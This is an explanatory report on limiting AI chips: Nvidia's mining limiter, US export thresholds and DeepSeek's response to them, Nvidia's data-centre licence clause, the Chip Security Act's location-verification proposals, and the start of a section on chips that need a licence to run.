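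In its second attempt, in May 2021, Nvidia changed the firmware so that new cards would not work with older drivers, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. Shops sold these cards with a "Lite Hash Rate" label. Wuebbling promised on Nvidia's blog, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that cards people already owned would keep their full speed. This was fairer to customers than Sony's approach, since buyers could read about the restriction on the box. The limiter also targeted mining precisely. The Chinese site Expreview measured a mining rate of about 21 MH/s on the revised RTX 3060 and no loss of speed in games, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021).

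TechPowerUp reports in *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* that NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced both the 70 per cent recovery and the full one. Tom's Hardware tested the claim in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and its RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to about 109. The limiters on two newer models held until NiceHash recovered 90 per cent of their mining speed, according to *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The limiter worked fairly well as a delay, since miners lost at least 30 per cent of their Ethereum speed on most new Nvidia gaming cards for about a year and then had only four months at full speed before Ethereum abandoned mining.

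It is much less clear whether the delay helped gamers. Nvidia's finance chief, quoted by Wccftech, said that more than 80 per cent of the current-generation gaming cards the company shipped in the summer quarter of 2021 had the limiter. TechSpot found that the average resale price of the RTX 3060 Ti fell by 6 per cent between July and August 2021, apparently because limited cards had arrived. But the price of the RTX 3070, which also came in a limited version, rose more than that of any other current card. Resale prices in 2021 followed Ethereum mining profits very closely, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023*, so Ethereum's value probably mattered more than the limiter.

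Miners dismissed the limiter. One had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s because those were the cards he could find, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. Another used his limited cards to mine a different currency, which the limiter did not affect. NiceHash said that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", though it makes its money from miners.

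According to TechPowerUp's figures, the average resale price of graphics cards fell to about $20 per MH/s of mining speed in the weeks after mid-May 2021. At that rate, an unlimited RTX 3060 Ti, which mines at 60 MH/s, was worth roughly $1,200 to a miner. The limiter cut this to $600, and the recovery to 70 per cent of full speed raised it to $840. Nvidia's list price was $399, so a miner who found a limited card at that price would still have bought it. To change that, Nvidia would have had to cut mining speed by about two thirds.

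Ethereum mining was also about the easiest workload to limit. Every miner had to do the same calculation, because the network rejected any other answer, so Nvidia knew what to look for and miners could not switch to a variant. AI developers have far more freedom to rearrange their calculations. If the mining limiter lasted about a year on most cards, a training limiter built the same way would probably do worse.

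### Slower links for China

The US government avoided the recognition problem by restricting chips according to their specifications. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip had both a speed score of 4,800 or more and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second or more for exchanging data with other chips. The speed score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

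Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it also reduced the data exchange rate of the much faster H100 and called the result the H800.

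| Chip | Speed score | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |

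Bandwidth matters because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so chips have to share the work and exchange data. Suppose eight chips each process different training examples. After every step they have to average their corrections to the weights, or they would end up with eight different models. Suppose also that each chip has to send 20 gigabytes per step and that the calculations take 0.2 seconds. An H100 sends 450 gigabytes a second (the 900 in the table counts both directions), so sending takes 0.044 seconds. An H800 sends 200 gigabytes a second, so sending takes 0.1 seconds. A full step then takes 0.244 seconds on the H100 and 0.3 seconds on the H800, or 23 per cent longer.

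That assumes the chip calculates first and sends afterwards. If programmers can have it send one batch of corrections while it calculates the next, a step takes about 0.2 seconds on either chip, and the cut causes almost no delay.

### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did much the same thing on a larger scale. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The paper ranks V3 level with or above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s and reported a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days for the whole cluster. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

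The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a scheme called DualPipe that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the exchanges, and asked hardware makers to build dedicated circuits for this. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as long to send as 16-bit ones. They avoided the common method of splitting every layer of the model across several chips, because it needs constant exchanges over the links that Nvidia had slowed down.

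Another measure reduced traffic between servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's H800 servers as joined by 400-gigabit cables, which carry 50 gigabytes a second, far less than the links inside a server. V3 consists largely of small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of 256 experts. If those eight were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slow cables eight times. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers, so it crosses the cables at most four times, and the faster links inside each server carry it the rest of the way. The export rule had not restricted these cables, and American clusters have the same bottleneck, so not all of DeepSeek's engineering was a response to export controls.

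*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, eleven times as many as V3. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. It also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

The comparison can also show how much the slower links reduced the H800's performance. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama used all of its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing each total by the chip-hours used gives roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per hour for both companies. Nearly all of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from a model that needs less arithmetic,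 which would have helped on any chip. The H800 did about as much work per hour as the H100, although the comparison favors the H800 because V3 was trained with 8-bit numbers, which both chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is strong evidence against the bandwidth limit but much weaker evidence against export controls in general, since the H800 was legal to buy and calculated at full speed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". IFP, a Washington think tank, quotes this remark in arguing for tighter controls.

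### From bandwidth to raw speed

The Commerce Department had dropped the bandwidth test more than a year before V3 appeared. In October 2023 it concluded that chips with slower links were still nearly as useful for training large models as the ones it had restricted. Under the new rule, any chip with a speed score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which stopped sales of the A800 and the H800. The rule also covered chips that scored 1,600 or more if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could have replaced one chip scoring 5,100 with three scoring 1,700 each. If each of those three measured 250 square millimetres, its density would be 6.8 and it would need a licence. A lower tier covered some weaker data-centre chips, including those that scored 2,400 or more with a density of at least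 1.6.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370. It had the full 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth between chips and faster memory than the H100, but only about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed. That made it poor for training but good for inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. IFP warned in 2025 that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, and called this more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison counts chips. In peak arithmetic, 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, though their capacity for running models would be a good deal greater than that figure suggests.

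In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia delivers strong Q2, rides data center demand*. President Trump reversed direction in December 2025, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review such sales case by case, subject to several conditions, rather than refusing them by default, as Financial Express explains in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The rule covers chips with a speed score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

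As of December 2026, an American company may, with a licence, sell China a chip that scores more than three times the 2022 threshold. The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Few of the permitted chips have reached mainland China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic chips, held back large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

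### The data-centre clause

Nvidia's oldest limit of this kind protected its prices. For years the company had slowed double-precision calculations on its GeForce gaming cards. Many scientific programs need this high level of precision, but games do not. Businesses that wanted fast double precision had to buy the expensive Tesla cards. AI work doesn't need it, and as that work grew rapidly, customers began filling data centres with GeForce cards, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*. At the time, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost about $700 and a Tesla V100 about $9,000, by Digital Trends' figures.

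Nvidia responded by adding a sentence to the licence for its drivers, and the cards are of little use without those drivers. The sentence barred "datacenter deployment" of the software for GeForce and Titan cards, except for blockchain processing. Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* dates the change to 30 November, but The Register (2018) found no such clause in a copy of the licence from 31 December 2017 and noticed it a few days later. Nvidia said that it had not designed these cards for data centres. According to DatacenterDynamics, many customers saw the clause as a way to make them pay for Teslas. The blockchain exception supports their view, because a card that can mine day and night in a data centre can presumably train a model there.

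Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 still has the clause but not the exception. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must destroy all copies of the software. Neither the original terms nor the current ones define a data centre. A warehouse with a thousand cards surely counts as one, and Lambda thought a small rack in an office probably doesn't, but it is unclear whether a university department's room full of machines does.

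TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs* raised the question in 2018 of how Nvidia would enforce this, and there is still little public evidence of how it does. Nvidia told reporters that year that it did not mean to stop researchers' smaller projects. Several cloud companies openly rent out GeForce cards by the hour, which suggests that enforcement is selective at best, unless they have private agreements with Nvidia. The current licence sends most disputes to arbitration, which is usually confidential, so Nvidia could be pressing customers to comply with little public record of it. A letter from Nvidia, the only supplier of the drivers, might be enough to persuade a company that also needs to buy its data-centre chips.

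The clause did not stop everyone. Chinese companies bought up the country's stock of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, for AI work, according to TechPowerUp. After the 2023 export rule covered that card, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with AI performance reduced to stay under the rule's threshold. Some later proposals call for redesigning consumer cards so that they cannot train AI at all.

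### Software, silicon and contract compared

Nvidia's three limits failed in different ways. The mining limiter was the most precise, since it slowed one calculation without affecting games, and Nvidia could repair it on new cards. But software can be copied for free, so a mistake in one Nvidia driver unlocked every RTX 3060 that could run it, and one NiceHash program later unlocked most of the other limited cards.

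Workarounds for a limit built into the silicon do not spread that way. DeepSeek's methods got more out of the H800's links without making them any faster, and another company would have to design its own model and software around the same limit. But somebody has to decide years in advance which specification will matter. Nvidia limited double precision, which AI made irrelevant, and the US government limited bandwidth until programmers learned to hide the delay. Limiting total calculating speed is safer, because every training run needs arithmetic, but it also makes the chip worse at everything else. A Chinese hospital that wants to analyse scans gets the same slow chip as a military laboratory. One proposal aims to make the limit more selective by letting chips exchange data quickly only within a preset group.

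A contract can make distinctions that are hard to build into hardware, such as between home gaming and data centre use. It costs almost nothing to write, and its terms can change with the next driver. But it restrains only those who have something to lose by breaking it, and everyone else can still use the card at full speed.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that fixed limits like the export thresholds are no use for chips meant to run frontier models. It proposes hardware that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when needed, with the control placed where the model cannot reach it. The hospital would then normally get full speed. But someone still has to decide when to slow the chip down. If that depends on what the chip is calculating, its designers have to recognise a particular workload, as Nvidia did with Ethereum mining, and this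 one is much harder to recognise.

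## Checking where a chip is: the Chip Security Act

Export limits on AI chips work only if buyers outside China keep the chips they import. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking where exported chips have gone. It would not make any chip slower. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

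### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The most quoted estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Campaigners tend to leave out the range. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, gives only the median and values those chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. That many chips would be enough for 68 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

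Epoch AI later estimated a somewhat higher figure, though its median falls within the CNAS range. The estimate covers chips and servers that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese customers rent elsewhere, which is generally legal. Its evidence on diverted chips comes mainly from indictments and press reports, which helps explain why the ranges are so wide. For example, $500 million worth of smuggled chips found by prosecutors and journalists in a year would imply a total of $1.5 billion if they had found a third of all smuggling, but $10 billion if they had found a twentieth.

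Documented shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped routes into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. It identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the purchases alone don't show that any chip went to China.

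According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia has called the chip diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. This may be a fair description of the known cases, but it doesn't account for any undetected ones.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. Prosecutors say an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million worth allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also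 say replica servers misled inspectors. None of this has been proved in court. The replicas matter for the bill because a replica can fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but it cannot sign a message with a real chip's key.

### Timing a reply

The law-journal article *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts the ways of locating a chip into three groups. A device can report its own position, an observer can infer it from the network's layout, or a server can time the device's replies.

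GPS is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls, and people can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Timing a chip's replies is much less precise but harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that chipmakers could soon do this with software alone, probably for less than $1 million. The method relies on the signing key that chips such as the H100 already hold for attestation, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

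Checking a chip's location by signal delay requires "landmark" servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a company near Kuala Lumpur has imported a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore.

1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The number travels along 400 km of cable to the data centre, which takes 2 ms.
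3. The chip signs the number with its private key. Signing and passing through network equipment take 4 ms in total.
4. The reply travels back in another 2 ms, and the server stops the clock at 8 ms.
5. The server checks the signature, halves the 8 ms to get 4 ms each way, and multiplies by 200 to get 800 km.

The chip is really 400 km away by cable. But the 8 ms includes an unknown amount of signing time, so it shows only that the chip is within 800 km. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal would take 13 ms each way, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply over fibre in less than 26 ms, however quickly it signed.

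A cautious regulator would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in empty space, because radio links can be faster than fibre. At that speed, the 8 ms reply means the chip is within 1,200 km, still less than halfway to Shenzhen.

Whoever holds the chip can delay its reply, which makes the chip look further away. But no signal can travel faster than light, so nobody can make a distant chip look close as long as its key stays inside it. A smuggler needs a chip in Shenzhen to look as if it is in Malaysia, and adding delay would only make it look further from Malaysia.

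The fastest reply therefore sets the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be, so the server can ignore the day's other replies. If 99 replies take 40 ms because the network is busy and one takes 8 ms, the chip was within 800 km of the server when it sent that one.

The chip also has to sign quickly, since every millisecond it spends signing adds 100 km to the limit. If the chip near Kuala Lumpur took 25 ms to sign, its reply would take at least 29 ms. The server could then establish only that the chip was within 2,900 km of it, a range that includes Shenzhen.

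Distance from China matters just as much. Singapore is a long way from China, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi could rule out all of China only if the reply arrived in well under 2 ms, which leaves almost no time for signing. In such places officials would probably need other checks.

### What the timing misses

A chip can't reply while it is switched off or packed in a crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that timing a chip's replies reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone installs them. Chips are also easiest to move at that stage.

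A chip can go silent for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, a repair or an owner keeping its network off the internet. Suppose exporters have 100,000 chips abroad. In a given week, 2,000 are silent for innocent reasons and another 500 because smugglers took them. Only one in five silent chips has then been smuggled, so inspecting all 2,500 would mostly mean visiting honest customers. If half of the innocent chips come back online each week, only 125 of them are still silent after four weeks, while all 500 smuggled chips are. Waiting a month therefore makes the warning much more reliable, but it also gives smugglers a month to move the chips. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, $510 million worth of equipment moved in less than a month.

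IAPS suggests combining methods for this reason. Timing checks would flag anomalies, and a video or on-site inspection would follow. Video inspections are cheaper than on-site ones, but IAPS warns that a customer could stage one or generate fake footage with AI.

A stolen key is worse than a chip that doesn't respond, because it lets a chip pass the location check when it should fail. If somebody extracts a chip's private key, a computer in Singapore could sign for the chip while the chip works in Shenzhen. Each H100 has its own key, so a thief would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, which would be expensive unless a design flaw made it easy.

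Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Malaysia. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is meant to close this gap.

### What the bill requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the bill in the House of Representatives. On 28 June, he set out a detailed version for the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to study possible mechanisms and report to Congress, and 270 days to propose rules. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others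 the department adds.

The rules would cover AI chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centres. They would not cover gaming cards, ordinary central processors or the chips that route network traffic. They would not apply to any chip inside the United States, so if a smuggler bought an American company's chips and secretly shipped them abroad, those chips might have no mechanism for checking their location.

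Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be in the chip.

| Permitted check | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit or inventory | An inspector found the chips at the approved address that day | Expensive to repeat, and replicas may fool the inspector |
| Periodic statement by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm Commerce trusts | A company responsible for the chips vouches that none are missing | Depends on that company's honesty and records |
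| Timed replies to a landmark server | The chip is within a certain distance | Can't see chips that are off or in storage |
| Anything else Commerce accepts | The chip has very probably not been diverted | Depends on the method |

The statement in the second row is a company's promise about its stock, although the bill calls it an attestation. An American company using this option would have to show that it controls the chips continuously, including during repair and scrapping. A large cloud company could plausibly do this for its own data centres abroad. A small Malaysian company that buys servers from a distributor might find the timed replies easier.

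The bill would also let the department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips.

An earlier draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), would have required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 version, the final rule only "may include" a reporting duty, with time to repair a faulty mechanism first. Reuters' summary of the bill, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, still describes chipmakers notifying the government. If the June wording survives, the department will decide whether to impose that duty.

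The 2025 draft would also have required mechanisms for verifying a chip's location. The newer wording requires checking only whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. A customer in Thailand who moved chips to Indonesia without permission could pass that check, but would have failed under the 2025 draft.

After two years, the department would have to assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and could then require stronger ones. It could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice.

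### The clause on kill switches

Opponents of the bill fear that tracking will lead to kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. The June text provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, and it lists kill switches and geofencing as examples. The same wording covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

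The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the critics, claims that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. That overstates the clause, which means only that the act does not direct the department to require them. An official who wanted one could look for authority elsewhere, and another item in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A manufacturer could also install a kill switch voluntarily. Changing "direct" to "permit" would have brought the clause much closer to the ban that supporters describe.

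### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, *S. 1705*, on 8 May 2025 (Cotton, 2025). Huizenga introduced the House version a week later.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Chip Security Act*, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* both give a recorded vote of 42 to 0, which seems better supported. House committees often approve a bill by voice and hold the recorded vote later in the day, which would explain both accounts.

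The bill then moved into the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) expected it in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. By 11 November the Senate's version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)

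Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to approve including the three bills in the final defence package. Her sources said the bills had changed little. As of 4 December Congress had not published or passed the package, so the details of the June text could still change. A year earlier, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed another chip bill from that year's defence package. The company would find that harder to repeat because it has begun to require some tracking itself.

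### The legal basis for tracking

The Commerce Department could probably require some tracking without a new law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exporters need the department's permission to sell advanced chips to many countries and are not entitled to it. The department can therefore attach conditions, and a company that objects can choose not to export.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whether the bill imposes new duties on business. It concludes that adding a security mechanism to the licence conditions does not count as a new federal mandate, because nobody can presume that a licence will be approved. The bill does impose a mandate on companies that need no licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips, because they would have to supply information on request. The office expects this to cost them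 less than $214 million a year, the level at which US law treats such a mandate as significant.

A statute would therefore cover companies outside the licensing system. It would also require the department to use a power that is now optional, and to do so by set deadlines. A later administration could not drop that requirement simply by changing its licensing policy.

Export law suits chips better than section 1201, the law against breaking digital locks. Export rules still apply to an American chip when its first foreign buyer resells it, and they carry larger penalties. Breaking the bill's rules would count as violating the 2018 act, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. For the $300 million in chips in the earlier example, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with at most $25 million under section 1201.

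Collecting such a fine from a shell company in Southeast Asia would be hard. Foreign law can also be an obstacle, because some countries restrict sending data abroad, and those restrictions may cover a list of which chips are in which building. The June text requires the department to explain how its rules will work in these countries and to be flexible where necessary.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people can write rules and investigate suspicious cases, but they can't visit data centres all over the world, so exporters and their customers would do most of the checking.

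### For and against tracking

Supporters cite the risk of chips reaching the Chinese military. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that China's armed forces won't get them. Supporters also present tracking as a way to sell more chips. Senator Tom Cotton argued in his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* that better security would let the United States keep expanding foreign access to its technology. The June text partly reflects this argument by requiring the department to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries, but it would not oblige anyone to relax a rule.

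The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, Infobae reports. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

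The association had a point that a demonstration is different from a working system. Timing a signal to one H100 with a cooperative owner is easy, but nobody has done this for hundreds of thousands of chips behind company firewalls, with some owners trying to cheat. The objection is weaker against the bill as a whole, because an exporter could choose audits or company statements instead, and nobody doubts that these are possible. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that the timed signal was the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. That report also described it as the hardest to evade.

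The argument about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal protections, is harder to settle. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained one, citing American calls for chips with tracking. Days later Nvidia published a statement that the Action Fund quotes: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in means of control would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. It was willing to accept features like those that find a lost phone, because these are optional software that the user controls.

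A timed reply discloses which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but gives no access to the data or calculations, so it is not a backdoor in this sense. The risk is in the software that sends the reply, since any program that answers outside messages can have a flaw. The department would have to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, and prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it develops them.

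Location checks also create a problem of trust, because a foreign buyer can't easily verify that a chip's signed firmware does nothing else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether such controls would erode trust in American technology. China's questioning of Nvidia suggests that they can do so before they exist, though Beijing also had its own reasons to steer companies towards domestic chips. A customer in an allied country has more reason to believe Nvidia, but would still be listed in a US government register along with the location of its chips.

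### Nvidia's own tracker

Nvidia had meanwhile built much of what the bill calls for. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service that helps data-centre operators monitor their chips. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a way to see and optimise large fleets of chips in real time. The service is free, and customers install a program on their servers that sends readings on use, temperature, power and faults to an online dashboard.

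Fleet Intelligence also estimates which country a chip is in from how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the installed program is open source, so customers can inspect it, and that it cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to take part.

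Nvidia has since moved towards making its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some cloud companies. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, Tom's Hardware explains, so Nvidia can withhold these benefits from companies that decline. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds, to use the tool. Commerce Department auditors would then be able to verify which chips these companies have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

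This largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia. It also makes the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 less clear, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips, although it is still software the customer installs and has no kill switch.

The requirement has several gaps. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone uses. The announcement concerned neoclouds, but the routes C4ADS mapped also run through universities and middlemen. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that breaks it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can also change its policy at any time, which it could not do with a federal rule.

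A front company set up to make a single large purchase has little reason to fear losing its partner status. By the time its chips stop reporting, they may already be running in China, and neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to run.

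## Chips that need a licence to run

An operating licence is a signed file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it slows down or stops until its owner gets another licence. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its last licence ran out, even if nobody found it.

Two detailed proposals appeared in early 2024, one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, and the other by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for CNAS. The CNAS paper, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), addresses a weakness in export controls. Buyers in many countries can resell chips to China, so effective controls have to cover all those countries, which costs American companies sales and risks alienating partner nations. If chips needed licences to keep running, the United States could sell them more freely and refuse to renew particular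 owners' licences. CNAS suggests refusing renewal when an owner got the chip in breach of export rules or refuses a check that the law requires.

### From signature to slowdown

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the RAND design into a licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. Together they might work like this:

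1. A regulator signs a file that names chip 4471, gives the licence the number 13 and allows 10²¹ operations.
2. The owner copies the file to the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, which is why the technical literature calls this offline licensing.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer wrote into memory that nobody can change. It also checks the chip number and the licence number.
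4. The meter counts down from 10²¹ as the chip works.
5. At zero, the throttle cuts in. In RAND's version the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Each detail in the file blocks a particular way of cheating.

| Attempted cheat | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Writing a false licence | Only the regulator's private key can produce a valid signature |
| Using one licence on a thousand chips | The licence works only on the chip it names |
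| Using an old licence again | The chip accepts only a higher licence number than the last one |
| Switching the chip off to reset the meter | The count stays in protected memory that survives a power cut |

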